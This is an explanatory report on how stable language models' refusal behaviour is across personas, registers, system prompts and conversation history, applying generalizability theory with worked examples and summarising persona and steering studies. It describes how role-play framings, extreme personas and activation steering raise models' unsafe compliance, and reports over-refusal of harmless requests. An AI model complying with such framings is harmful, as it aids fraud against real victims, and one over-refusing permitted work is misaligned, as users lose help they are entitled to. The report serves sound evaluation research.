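# How much of a language model's refusal behaviour is stable, and how much depends on persona, register and prompt

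## What a refusal score measures and what it leaves out

Developers train large language models to decline certain requests, such as requests for help with a weapon or a fraud. A response that declines a request is a refusal. Refusals are easier to count than most of what people mean by safety, so developers and academics count them often. The public usually sees the result as a percentage beside a model's name.

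That percentage comes from presenting the requests in one way. Users may write formally or in slang, say who they are or leave it out, ask the model to play a part, and make the request at the start of a conversation or forty messages in. Working out how much of a model's refusal behaviour stays the same across these settings is partly a measurement problem, of a kind that psychologists and educational testers have worked on for more than a century.

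### How a refusal test runs

A tester starts with a list of requests, called items. An item remains the same item even if the tester changes its wording or setting. The tester sends the items to the model, and a judge labels each answer as a refusal or as something else. The judge may be a person, a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) or another language model. The refusal rate is the number of refusals divided by the number of answers.

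A careful test includes both harmful requests, which the model should refuse, and harmless ones, many on sensitive subjects, where refusal is an error called over-refusal. Anthropic describes lists of both kinds in its September 2026 system card, the document of test results published with Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The two lists cover the same sixteen policy areas and seven languages. For most models, the company reports results for each list both for the bare model, as other firms' software accesses it, and with the system prompt, the standing instructions that Anthropic's own chat product places before every conversation.

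The harmless list matters because a program that refused every message would score perfectly on the harmful one. That program would also turn away someone asking what to do about an accidental overdose, so it would be neither useful nor obviously safe. When a new model refuses more harmful requests than the old one did, only the harmless list can show whether it has become better at telling harmful from harmless or just more likely to refuse requests of any kind.

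Even with both lists, refusing is not the same as being safe, and the first problem is how answers are labelled. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts an answer as a refusal if it stays on the topic of a harmful request but leaves out everything a person could act on. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) has its judge choose between refusal, safe compliance and unsafe compliance, and a judge following those instructions could reasonably label the same answer safe compliance. If it did, the same set of answers would produce a different refusal rate in each paper.

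There is more agreement about the opposite case, an answer that opens with a disclaimer and then supplies the harmful material. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* and *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal* (2026) both count usable harmful help as compliance, whatever warnings or refusal phrases surround it. Both also keep a category for answers that are neither refusal nor compliance, such as degenerate repetition or, for a harmless request, a question asking the user to clarify. These answers stay in the total, so the refusal rate and the harmful-compliance rate need not add up to 100 per cent.

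OpenAI has moved further from counting refusals. Its 2025 paper on GPT-5 describes training that penalises any output that breaks the company's policy and otherwise rewards helpfulness. A model trained this way gives the permissible part of an answer to a dual-use question, one with both legitimate and harmful uses. Accordingly, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a "safe completion" rate as its main metric for challenging requests. This is how often the response and the model's actions stay within policy, whether or not the model declines. The card reports over-refusal separately. Such a model can have a low refusal rate and still do little harm.

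Neither kind of rate measures how often things go wrong in ordinary use. OpenAI built its main test set from conversations in which earlier models gave poor answers, and cautions against treating the error rates as typical of real traffic. It also warns that scores from different system cards are generally not comparable, because policies, graders and data sets change.

### One request in three settings

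Suppose a test item is a request for a text message that impersonates a named bank and persuades its customers to send their card PINs. Refusal is correct in every setting, because the message would work on its victims no matter who asked for it or why.

In the first setting, the model receives only the request, written as one well-formed sentence, with no system prompt. In the second, the model has a system prompt giving it the role of a con artist in a crime drama, and a user who claims to be the scriptwriter asks for the exact message the character sends. In the third, a user has been chatting about money trouble for half an hour in lower-case slang and getting sympathetic replies, then asks for the message in passing.

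One model might refuse in the first setting, write the message for the crime drama and refuse again in the sympathetic chat. Another might refuse in the first two settings and write the message in the third. A benchmark that contains only the first setting would give both models the same mark for this item, and that mark would be accurate for that setting.

Test settings can differ in persona, register, system prompt and conversation history, which together make up the condition in which the tester presents an item. A persona is an identity that the prompt gives either to the model (the con artist) or to the user (the scriptwriter). Register is the variety of language that a speaker chooses for a situation, here the tidy sentence or the slang. If the model refuses the bare request but complies in the crime drama, comparing the two doesn't show whether the con artist, the scriptwriter or the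 mere presence of a system prompt made the difference.

Unlike with the bank message, the correct answer to some requests depends on the conversation before them. OpenAI also tests conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals harmful intent, although the whole conversation can. A model behaves well if it answers the last message when it comes alone but responds more cautiously when it comes at the end of such a conversation. Anyone measuring instability therefore has to check that the correct answer stayed the same across conditions before counting a changed answer as unstable.

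Most refusal tests use one system prompt or none, no persona, no conversation history, one judge, and one register, usually that of whoever wrote the prompts. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) compares refusal in English and Somali but relies on a single judge model. The judge's safety layer blocked it from labelling 34 of the 800 answers, so a native-speaking author labelled those by hand. The paper recommends adding a judge from a different model family, because one model's tendencies in deciding what is safe may overlap with those of the models it grades. Anthropic's longer tests vary more. Policy experts specify a synthetic user's persona, aims and tactics, and a language model then writes that user's messages. The same model writes for every persona, however, so the personas probably all talk in a similar way.

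People conclude from the score that "this model refuses harmful requests", a claim with none of these restrictions. It also covers prompts that involve con artists, scriptwriters or slang. All the conditions to which the speaker intends the claim to apply make up its universe of conditions, and the test includes only a few of them, often just one.

### From true scores to universes

Classical test theory, the oldest formal account of test scores, grew out of work by the psychologist Charles Spearman in 1904. It treats an observed score as the sum of a true score and an error. The true score is the average a person would get over endless independent repetitions of the test. The error is the difference between that average and the score from one sitting, caused by things such as a lucky guess, a headache or a generous marker. A test is reliable when errors are small compared with the real differences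 between people.

Shavelson and Webb (1981) explain in *Generalizability Theory* why later researchers found classical theory too coarse. A person's score can shift with the form of the test, the occasion and the tester. Classical theory combines all these shifts into a single error term, so someone who learns that the error is large still does not know whether to write more questions or hire more markers.

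If every repetition of a refusal test uses the same system prompt and the same judge, their effects recur each time and become part of the true score. A model might refuse harmful requests only because a certain system prompt tells it to. Repeated tests with that prompt would give a high and very steady score. The measurement would be reliable by the standards of classical test theory, but a customer who writes a different system prompt couldn't rely on the model to refuse.

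In 1963 Lee Cronbach, Nageswari Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser published a different approach, which became known as generalizability theory. Most researchers date it from the book the three wrote with Harinder Nanda in 1972, although Brennan and Liao (2020), in *Generalizability Theory References*, point out that the group did the research mainly in the 1960s. Someone who uses a test score to make a decision rarely cares about the particular questions or marker, since others would have served as well. In generalizability theory, the tester therefore specifies which observations would have been equally acceptable. That whole set is called the universe, and a person's average over it is their universe score. Reliability becomes a matter of how accurately one can generalise from the observations actually made to the universe score. People with different purposes will have different universes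 in mind, so the same observed score may support one person's conclusion well and another's badly.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on testing AI systems, treats a benchmark's items, the judge who graded them and the day of the run as a sample from the items, judges and days that the tester might have used. In one hypothetical example, a colleague reruns an evaluation with a slightly different prompt template and finds that the top two models have swapped places. The chapter also distinguishes consistency from correctness, since a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high is consistent but wrong. A refusal score could likewise stay the same across every persona and still rest on a poor definition of harm.

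### Facets and designs

Brennan (1992), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, defines a facet as a set of similar conditions of measurement. His running example is a writing test with two facets, the essay prompts and the raters who mark the essays. The facets of a refusal test are its items, personas, registers, system prompts, histories and judges, even if the tester hasn't considered them. The model is the object of measurement, which Shavelson and Webb distinguish from facets because differences in the object are not a source of error. In a refusal test, differences between models are what the tester wants to find. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) likewise treats models as the object of measurement, and benchmarks and scaffolds (software around a model that organises its work, for instance by giving it tools) as facets. Researchers can choose other objects. *How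 much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) uses each model's profile of preferences over a set of outcomes as the object, and treats the instrument that elicits them as a facet.

Two facets are crossed when every condition of one is paired with every condition of the other. Shavelson and Webb describe a study in which two interviewers each interviewed the same twenty survivors of a disaster, and two raters scored the interviews for signs of psychiatric impairment. Survivors, interviewers and raters were all crossed. In a crossed refusal test, every model would get every item under every persona, and every judge would label every answer.

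One facet is nested in another when each condition of the outer facet has its own set of conditions from the inner one. Suppose a tester writes fifty requests for a teacher persona and fifty different requests for a hacker persona. The requests are nested in the personas. If the model refuses more often with the hacker persona, the reason may be that those requests were more harmful.

Nesting also arises in less obvious places. Some of OpenAI's tests use an automated attacker that adjusts each message to the model's earlier replies. This is realistic, but each model receives different messages, so a gap between two models may partly reflect what the attacker sent them. Anthropic grades its longer conversations against a separate rubric for each area of risk, and therefore tells readers not to compare scores between areas. A low score in one area could reflect the area itself or a strict rubric,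 and testers can't tell which from the data. Crossed designs need more runs, but they let testers separate these sources of variation.

The last distinction is between random and fixed facets. A facet is random when the tester would have accepted other conditions from the same universe just as readily and wants the conclusion to cover them too. It is fixed when the conclusion covers only the conditions tested. "Random" is slightly loose here, since nobody has a complete list of personas to sample from and testers use the ones that occur to them. System prompts can be a random or a fixed facet, depending on the claim. For a claim about Anthropic's own chat product, the default system prompt is fixed, and testing with that prompt alone is reasonable. For a claim about the model that other firms build on with their own instructions, system prompts are a random facet, and the default is one draw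 from it.

Brennan leaves this choice to the investigator, but adds that others must look closely at the investigator's universe before relying on the result. Investigators may be tempted to choose a small universe because differences along a fixed facet no longer count as error, which makes the score look more dependable. But they then can't infer anything about conditions outside the test. If every facet is fixed, error disappears by definition, though Brennan points out that no measurement procedure is that precise.

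A tester can also fix a facet without meaning to. Brennan (2017), in *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects*, calls this "the problem of one". When the data contain only one condition of a facet, nothing in them shows that the facet exists. The score combines the model's general tendency to refuse with its reaction to that one condition, but all of it is attributed to the model, so the score looks more generalisable than it is.

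Adding items or repeating the study in the same form will not show how much scores depend on the missing facet. Brennan gives the example of an organisation that calls its essay scoring reliable because pairs of raters agree closely in a long series of analyses, each of which uses one essay prompt. Every analysis has the same flaw, so their average has it too. The same problem arises when ten laboratories each test refusal under a single system prompt of their own and each report a reliable score. A study that tests the same models under at least two conditions of the missing facet does help, even if it is small.

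Testing many models on the same items under different personas, registers, system prompts, histories and judges makes it possible to measure how much of the variation in refusal comes from the models themselves, how much from the conditions, and how much from particular models' reactions to particular conditions. How many conditions an evaluator must sample before claiming, without naming a setting, that a model refuses harmful requests depends on this breakdown. A handful will do if nearly all the variation comes from the models themselves. But if much of it comes from how particular models react to particular settings, even a very long list of requests under one system prompt will not be enough.

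## Splitting refusal variance into its parts

Generalizability theorists call a study that produces this breakdown a G-study. A tester can follow it with a D-study, which uses the results to predict how precise a planned evaluation would be.

The variance of the scores is their average squared distance from the mean. Statisticians use it here to measure variation because the variances of independent effects add up to the total variance, so they can divide that total among its sources. Each source's part is called a variance component.

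### The seven components

Suppose that every model gets every item under every condition, and that one judge gives each answer a 1 if it is a refusal and a 0 if it is anything else. For model p, item i and condition c, the score is

score = μ + ν(p) + ν(i) + ν(c) + ν(pi) + ν(pc) + ν(ic) + ν(pic,e)

The p stands for "person", since the theory comes from educational testing. The first term, μ, is the refusal rate over all models, items and conditions. Each later term is an amount that raises or lowers the score beyond what the simpler terms predict. For example, ν(c) is the effect of a persona on models in general, and ν(pc) is the extra effect it has on this model. If the effects are independent, the variance of the scores is the sum of seven components:

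σ²(score) = σ²(p) + σ²(i) + σ²(c) + σ²(pi) + σ²(pc) + σ²(ic) + σ²(pic,e)

| Component | What it means for refusal |
|---|---|
| σ²(p), model | Some models refuse more than others, on average over all items and conditions. |
| σ²(i), item | Some requests get more refusals than others from models in general. |
| σ²(c), condition | Some settings raise or lower refusal in all models by the same amount. |
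| σ²(pi), model by item | One model is unusually lax about fraud and another about weapons, whatever the setting. |
| σ²(pc), model by condition | A persona weakens one model's refusals more than another's, over all items. |
| σ²(ic), item by condition | A crime-drama setting gets fraud requests past most models but makes little difference to weapons requests. |
| σ²(pic,e), model by item by condition, plus noise | One model writes the fake bank message only in the crime drama, or happened to write it this time. |

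A good test contains both easy and hard requests, so a large σ²(i) is not a problem. A large σ²(c) is a problem for readers who treat a score as a level of safety, because a different system prompt would have given a different level, but not for readers who only want to know which model refuses most. A large σ²(pc) is a problem for both kinds of reader.

*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) applies the same scheme to essays. It estimates seven components, with writers in place of models, and with tasks and raters as the facets. If a refusal tester also varied the judge, there would be fifteen components, and more still if persona, register and conversation history were each a separate facet. Testers often avoid this by treating each complete setting as one condition. A large σ²(pc) then shows that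 models react differently to settings, but not which element of the setting they react to.

### Why one run is not enough

The last component has two labels because it combines the three-way interaction with random variation. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a model can refuse a request and then comply when asked again in exactly the same way. Suppose a tester asks a model once for the bank message in the crime-drama setting and the model writes it, although it refuses other frauds in that setting and refuses the bank message elsewhere. The model may write the message every time in that setting, which would be a three-way interaction, or it may write it only one time in ten, in which case the tester saw it by chance.

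Stanford AIMS Lab calculates how much of the variance is due to chance. If a model refuses with probability P, the variance of a single answer is P(1 − P), which is 0.25 at a probability of 50 per cent, about 0.056 at 94 per cent and zero if the model always refuses. When a tester has only one answer for each combination of model, item and condition, the estimate of P is always 0 or 1, and the tester can't separate the model's reaction to that item and condition from chance in the leftover variance. Repeated runs make this possible, because answers to an identical prompt can differ only by chance. Ten compliances in ten runs would suggest a steady reaction, and five in ten would suggest that the model is about equally likely to comply or refuse.

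*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* reports both parts, from a study that ran every combination of model, question format and outcome five times. The three-way interaction accounted for 18.6 per cent of the total variance, and differences between identical runs accounted for 31.1 per cent. With only one run per combination, the study could not have separated the two or shown that most of their combined variance, about half the total, was noise.

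A model's temperature controls the randomness of its word choice. Messing (2026) warns in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that setting it to zero to remove the noise only makes the answers look more certain than they are. At zero, the model takes the most likely word at each step, even where a refusal is only slightly more likely than compliance. Users who run the same model at a normal temperature will get both refusals and compliance.

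### Three models under two prompts

The estimation is easiest to follow with a small invented example. A tester has tried three models on the same long list of harmful requests, first under a neutral system prompt and then under a prompt that gives the model a persona. The refusal rates are:

| | Neutral prompt | Persona | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Model B | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.775 |
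| Model C | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.575 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Model A's refusal rate is ten points higher than model B's under the neutral prompt, but fifteen points lower under the persona.

These rates cover a whole list, so they don't show results for individual items. That leaves three variance components to estimate, for the model, the condition and their interaction, and the interaction component still contains some noise. Shavelson and Webb describe the standard method, which begins with sums of squares.

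For the models, the tester subtracts the overall average of 0.70 from each model's average. The differences are 0.05, 0.075 and −0.125, and their squares add up to 0.02375. Each model's average comes from two rates, so the tester doubles this to get 0.0475. For the conditions, the differences are 0.10 and −0.10. Their squares add up to 0.02, which the tester multiplies by three, for the three models, to get 0.06.

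The interaction is the variation left over after accounting for these averages. The persona lowers refusal by 20 points on average. If it had lowered every model by exactly 20 points, the refusal rates under the persona would have been 0.70 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.50 for C. A's rate was 10 points lower than that, B's was 15 points higher and C's was 5 points lower. The calculation splits each gap evenly between the model's two rates, which gives deviations of 0.05, 0.075 and 0.025 in each column. The squares of these six deviations add up to 0.0175.

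The tester then divides each sum by its degrees of freedom, the number of deviations that can vary freely given that they must add up to zero. There are two for the models, one for the conditions and two for the interaction. The resulting mean squares are 0.02375 for the models, 0.06 for the conditions and 0.00875 for the interaction.

The mean square for models is not yet the variance due to models. Even if all three refused equally often over every possible condition, their averages over just two conditions would differ, because each model reacts to those two in its own way. Statistical theory gives the value that each mean square would have on average if someone repeated the study many times with new models and conditions. These expected mean squares are:

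interaction: σ²(pc,e)

model: σ²(pc,e) + 2σ²(p)

condition: σ²(pc,e) + 3σ²(c)

The tester sets each observed mean square equal to its expected value and solves for the variance components. The interaction component is 0.00875. The model component is (0.02375 − 0.00875) / 2 = 0.0075, and the condition component is (0.06 − 0.00875) / 3 = 0.0171. So about 23 per cent of the variance comes from the models, 51 per cent from the conditions and 26 per cent from differences in how the models react to the conditions.

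How much of the interaction is noise depends on the number of requests behind each rate. With 100 requests, chance could account for at most about 0.0019 of the interaction's 0.00875, but with 20 it could account for all of it.

When the tester keeps the items separate, the method is the same but has seven equations. With n(i) items and n(c) conditions, the one for models becomes

σ²(p) = [MS(p) − MS(pi) − MS(pc) + MS(pic)] / [n(i) × n(c)]

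where MS is a mean square. The last one goes back in because the two before it each contain it, so the tester has subtracted it twice.

### Relative and absolute error

A buyer who wants the model that refuses most doesn't mind if a persona lowers every model by 20 points, since the order stays the same. The order changes only when models react differently. Relative error therefore consists of the components that combine the model with something else, each divided by the number of observations that the tester averages over:

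relative error = σ²(pi) / n(i) + σ²(pc) / n(c) + σ²(pic,e) / [n(i) × n(c)]

The G coefficient is the share of the variance in averaged scores that reflects real differences between models:

G = σ²(p) / [σ²(p) + relative error]

With one condition, G in the example is 0.0075 / (0.0075 + 0.00875), or 0.46. The denominator, 0.01625, is also the average of the variance between the three models under the neutral prompt (0.01) and under the persona (0.0225). Someone who tests with one prompt attributes all of this variance to the models, although less than half would carry over to other prompts. This is Brennan's "problem of one", in which the tester's estimate of σ²(p) is really an estimate of σ²(p) + σ²(pc).

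Averaging over two conditions halves the interaction term to 0.004375 and raises G to 0.63. Adding more requests would not reduce this term, because σ²(pc) is not divided by n(i).

Now suppose that the buyer has a rule that a model must refuse at least 65 per cent of harmful requests. Under the neutral prompt all three models pass. Under the persona only B does, mainly because the persona lowers refusal in general. A general drop like this counts as error when the level of the score matters. Absolute error therefore includes everything in relative error and adds the components that shift all the models together:

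absolute error = relative error + σ²(i) / n(i) + σ²(c) / n(c) + σ²(ic) / [n(i) × n(c)]

The dependability coefficient, Φ, has the same form as G but with absolute error in the denominator. For one condition it is 0.0075 / (0.0075 + 0.0171 + 0.00875), or 0.23, which is half of G. With two conditions it is 0.37. Φ is never higher than G, and the two are equal only if the items and conditions have no general effect.

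Messing gives a real example of each kind of decision. Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' votes, so it needs only relative precision. Absolute precision is necessary for AILuminate, a safety benchmark that grades models against a fixed standard. Authors don't always distinguish the two coefficients by name. Stanford AIMS Lab at one point uses "generalizability coefficient" for a ratio with item variance in the denominator, which is closer to Φ by the definitions above.

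G and Φ measure how well a test distinguishes between models, so a low value is not evidence that the models are unsafe. If every model refused 99 per cent of harmful requests in every setting, the models would barely differ, and both coefficients could be near zero. The error in percentage points is more informative in that case, and it would be very small. In the example, the absolute error with one condition is 0.0258. Its square root is 0.16, so a refusal rate measured in one condition would typically differ from the model's average over all conditions by about 16 points.

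### Restricted maximum likelihood

The mean-square method needs a complete table, with a score for every model under every condition. Real tables often have gaps, for instance because one company's software rejects a certain system prompt or a judge can't label some of the answers. Testers then usually use restricted maximum likelihood (REML), which tries different values for all the variance components together and keeps the set that makes the observed scores most likely.

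Ordinary maximum likelihood treats the averages in the data as the true averages, so it slightly underestimates the variation around them. Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) corrects this by accounting for the uncertainty in those averages. When the table is complete and no component comes out negative, REML gives the same estimates as the mean squares, so it would return 0.0075, 0.0171 and 0.00875 for the three models above.

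When some data are missing, the choice of method can change the result noticeably. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, one of the six models had no usable results on one of the four benchmarks. The mean-square analysis had to exclude that model and gave a G of 0.25 for the other five. REML could include all six and gave 0.37.

### Percentages and log odds

So far the example has treated ten percentage points as the same amount everywhere on the scale. Many statistical models of yes-or-no answers use log odds instead. The odds of refusal are the number of refusals for each non-refusal, so a rate of 50 per cent has odds of 1 and a rate of 94 per cent has odds of nearly 16. The log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, measured in logits. An increase of one logit raises a refusal rate of 50 per cent to 73 per cent, but a rate of 94 per cent only to about 98 per cent.

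The choice of scale affects what counts as an interaction. If a persona lowers every model's log odds of refusal by exactly 1, a model that refused half of the requests drops to 27 per cent, a loss of 23 points, while a model that refused 94 per cent drops to 85, a loss of 9. A tester working in percentages will report a model-by-condition interaction, but one working in log odds will find only a general effect of the condition.

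If the tester converts the three invented models' six rates to log odds and repeats the calculation, the one-condition G also changes, falling from 0.46 to 0.36. B has the higher average in percentages, 77.5 against 75, but A has the higher average in log odds, 1.30 against 1.24, because its 90 per cent under the neutral prompt counts for more on that scale.

Messing found a much larger shift in real data. Three language models judged 141 answers to prompts from AILuminate and labelled 94 per cent of them safe. The largest component was the interaction between item and judge, meaning disagreement over which answers were safe. It made up 44 per cent of the variance on the probability scale and 87 per cent on the log-odds scale. The log-odds share is higher partly because a logistic model fixes the variance due to chance at about 3.3, which was only 1.8 per cent of the total here. This implies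 that the item-by-judge effects had a standard deviation of more than 12 logits. Effects that large suggest that each judge gave nearly the same verdict on an item every time, so the 87 per cent probably reflects the judges' consistency as much as how far they disagreed.

The choice between percentages and log odds depends on the purpose. Estimating how many harmful answers a deployed model will give requires percentages, because that number depends on the model's failure rate. Log odds are better for comparing proportional changes. When a model's refusal rate on harmful requests rises from 94 to 98 per cent, its failures fall by two thirds, but the gain looks small when expressed as four percentage points. A rate of 100 per cent has infinite log odds, so a tester with such rates must fit a logistic model to the individual answers instead of converting the rates directly.

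Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, stress that a nonlinear change of scale can markedly change reliability results, and that testers should report reliability on the scale used for decisions. For refusal, that scale is nearly always the percentage. Messing also uses percentages for the main results, partly because the formulas for planning a study are simpler, but cautions that the shares of variance won't carry over to a test with a different overall rate of safe answers.

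### Where the estimates mislead

The mean-square method subtracts one quantity from another, so it can give a negative estimate of a variance, even though a true variance is never negative. This happens in the example if the tester leaves out model C. The averages of A and B are almost equal, so the mean square for models is only 0.000625, compared with 0.015625 for the interaction, and the model component comes out at −0.0075. Researchers usually replace a negative estimate with zero, which here makes G zero as well.

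Two models under two prompts provide too little information to detect a general difference, so we can't conclude that A and B refuse equally often over all conditions. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* interprets its own zeros the same way. On four of its fifteen outcomes, the model component came out below zero, which it attributes to the design's failure to separate models from noise. Three of the paper's seven components are zero for a different reason. Before the analysis, the author rescaled the scores for each model and question format to a common average, which forces these components to be zero whatever the data.

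Brennan notes that the ordinary mean-square estimates are unbiased, meaning that over many studies they would average out to the true value. This holds only if negative estimates stay in the average, so replacing them with zero across a literature will overstate small components. REML avoids negative values by stopping at zero. Messing says that REML estimates routinely stop there when the true component is small, and that researchers should report it when they do.

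Having only a few models is a more serious problem. Even if the three models in the example had exactly the same refusal rate over the whole universe of conditions, the mean square for models would be at least 2.7 times the one for the interaction, as it is here, about 27 per cent of the time. This calculation makes the usual assumption that effects follow a normal distribution. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the G of 0.46 runs from 0 to 0.98, so the three models provide almost no information about the true value of G.

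Estimates from five models are not much more precise. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, the G of 0.25 has an interval from 0.00 to 0.88, and reasonable changes to the analysis moved the estimate between 0.00 and 0.58. The paper concludes that its data are insufficient to determine whether a composite safety score is reliable, and advises against basing deployment decisions on one. More requests would have done little to narrow the interval, because the study had too few models.

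An estimated share of variance can also be well above zero when there is no true effect. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* tests for this by simulating 200 studies of the same size as the real one, in which the question format had no effect on the models' preferences. The analysis still attributed an average share of 0.28 to the format, when the correct share was zero. The real study's share was 0.88, well above that average, but a share of 0.30 would not have been evidence of an effect. Few published decompositions include a check like this, although it requires only computer time.

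Using too few conditions causes a similar problem. In the example, the condition component is estimated from a single difference between two prompts. In Messing's simulations, when a facet had about three levels, intervals that should contain the true value 95 per cent of the time did so only 80 to 90 per cent of the time.

Even precise estimates apply only to the kinds of models and conditions that the tester sampled. A tester might add a fourth model, D, which has almost no safety training and refuses 10 per cent of the requests under the neutral prompt and 5 per cent under the persona. The model component would rise from 0.0075 to 0.101 and the one-condition G from 0.46 to 0.92, while the interaction would stay at about 0.009. A and B would still change places under the persona. The higher G would not help a buyer choose between them, because it mostly reflects how easy it is to tell D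 from the rest. Studies that mix old, small or deliberately unrestricted models with the latest commercial ones will tend to report high values for this reason.

Educational testers face the same problem with students. Gui (2026), in *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions*, cites a study of automated essay scoring by Wilson and colleagues. Under the same scoring system, two essay prompts per genre were enough for a reliability of 0.90 among ordinary writers, while struggling writers needed four or five. Gui takes such results to show that how dependable a measurement is depends on both its design and the population measured.

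Models can also drop out of the sample because of the behaviour under study. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* began with eight models but could analyse only five, because the others left too many gaps. Claude, one of the three excluded, had refused 18.4 per cent of the questions. In a study of refusal, excluding models that decline to answer in the required form would remove some of the variation the study is meant to measure.

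The choice of conditions matters just as much. Messing had a language model write the alternative wordings of each judge's instructions, and treats the estimate of sensitivity to wording as a lower bound because people working independently would probably have written more varied versions. The choice of personas also affects the estimate. With the same models and requests, a tester will probably find a small σ²(pc) using ten kinds of polite professional, but may find a large one if the personas include the con artist.

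## How personas change refusal

The company that deploys a model usually chooses the model's persona and often writes it into a system prompt that users never see. Users choose their own personas, and the model can't check whether they are telling the truth. A user's identity can change the correct answer, since a model might reasonably tell a hospital pharmacist more about lethal doses than it would tell an anonymous stranger.

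Researchers also use "persona" for an identity that belongs to neither the model nor the user, as when they ask the model how a Muslim person would label a text. A result about one kind of persona may not hold for the others.

### Personas given to the model

In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave four open-weight models 25 personas based on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). A system prompt of about 50 words described each persona, and the models received about 380 harmful requests in eight areas, such as fraud and violence. The classifier Llama Guard 3 labelled each answer safe or unsafe, so the results measure how often the models gave harmful help rather than how often they refused.

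These are the percentages of unsafe answers for six of the personas:

| Persona | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3.5 9B | Qwen3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral (all traits moderate) | 3.3 | 10.7 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| High agreeableness | 2.7 | 7.0 | 10.2 | 10.3 |
| Low agreeableness | 11.3 | 20.8 | 40.5 | 47.8 |
| Low conscientiousness | 41.4 | 42.0 | 35.2 | 47.0 |
| Anxious and impulsive | 39.2 | 37.3 | 34.0 | 37.3 |
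| Calm authority | 14.7 | 47.8 | 37.2 | 43.5 |

Under the neutral persona, Llama and the smaller Qwen model have almost the same rate. A low-agreeableness persona adds 8 points to Llama's rate and nearly 38 to Qwen's.

Even so, much the same personas led to the most unsafe answers in all four models. Li and colleagues ranked the personas by unsafe answers for each model. The rankings correlated at 0.96 between the two sizes of Qwen3.5, and at 0.71 to 0.76 for the other five pairs of models.

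Rank correlations don't measure the size of the effects. The mean-square method, applied to the published rates for all 25 personas, attributes about 67 per cent of the variance to the personas, 14 per cent to the models, and 19 per cent to noise and the interaction between persona and model. Little of that 19 per cent is likely to be noise, because repeated runs gave nearly identical rates and random variation in which requests were chosen could explain only about a tenth of it.

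The G coefficient for a test with a single persona is 0.43, so less than half of the variance between models under one of these personas would carry over to the others. Because only four models were tested, the 95 per cent interval is wide, from 0.16 to 0.92. The personas were also deliberately extreme, and milder ones would probably account for a smaller share of the variance.

Li and colleagues also induced the personas by activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity directly instead of describing a personality in the prompt, and got very different results. Llama gave unsafe answers 3.7 per cent of the time when a system prompt described a conscientious and cooperative persona, and 81.8 per cent of the time when steering induced it, the highest rate of any steered persona. Gemma's rate was between 9.5 and 11.7 per cent for every steered persona. The paper reports a rank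 correlation of 0.70 between Llama and Gemma under steering, but the rates for individual personas in its table give a correlation of only about 0.24.

For steering, the mean-square split attributes 88 per cent of the variation to the models, none to the personas and 12 per cent to the rest. The models' share is so high mainly because Llama averaged 62 per cent unsafe answers, while the others averaged between 3.5 and 11 per cent. A company that lets customers write system prompts but not alter the model's internals can test with prompts alone. The developer of an open-weight model can't, because users can also steer it, and a test with persona prompts would not have predicted which steered personas were dangerous.

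All of these tests used single messages. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that in longer conversations, models with a persona gradually come to refuse unsafe requests about as often as models without one.

Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) also used Big Five prompts in *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, testing five models including GPT-4.1. Prompting for low conscientiousness again worsened scores on several safety benchmarks, though the size of the effect varied between models. Most of these benchmarks are multiple-choice tests of qualities such as truthfulness and ethical judgement, so they provide only indirect evidence about refusal.

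Direct counts of refusals show that a persona can make one model refuse more and another refuse less. For *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1.4 million answers from Qwen-Turbo, Ernie 4.5 Turbo, DeepSeek-V3 and Hunyuan-Standard. A system prompt told the model to speak exactly like a certain person, such as "a good person", "a nasty person" or a historical dictator. The user then asked it to say something about one of 240 social groups, using one of six versions of the request, including "say something good" and "say something toxic".

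For each model, the researchers compared refusal under each kind of persona with refusal under no persona. Most personas lowered refusal in Qwen and Ernie. In DeepSeek, some raised it and others lowered it or made little difference, and in Hunyuan the effects were weaker. Even "a good person" lowered refusal in Qwen, Ernie and Hunyuan but raised it in DeepSeek. This interaction between persona and model would remain on the log-odds scale, because converting to log-odds doesn't change the direction of an effect.

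Negative personas made DeepSeek refuse more often, but the answers it did give became more toxic, in some cases by more than ten times on an automated scale. The comparison of refusal rates also pools all six versions of the request, so it can't show whether a persona made Qwen comply with requests for toxic remarks, which would be a failure, or reduced its over-refusal of requests for kind ones.

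Liu and colleagues counted a refusal only if the model refused in all three attempts, so a model that refuses 80 per cent of the time would score about 51 per cent. When *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) compared demographic groups, it counted a persona as refused if any of three runs failed to produce a valid answer. The same model would score 99 per cent under that rule. Readers can't compare refusal rates from the two studies without allowing for this difference.

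*Behavioral Coherence* asked models to answer a survey about abortion as each of 627 women with different backgrounds. Llama 3.1 8B refused for between 8 and 10 per cent of the personas in each run, and no other model refused. Across all runs, Llama refused at least once for 75 per cent of personas whose race was "Other" and for 8.1 per cent of White ones. The survey was harmless, so these were over-refusals. Testing only the other models would have shown no effect of these personas on refusal.

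A persona can also increase correct refusals. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, gave models the role of a safety monitor and sent them prompts designed to get around their safety training. On one set of these prompts, JailbreakBench, a long description of the role raised refusal from 53.2 to 70.9 per cent, a gain of 17.7 points. A minimal description added 8.9 points.

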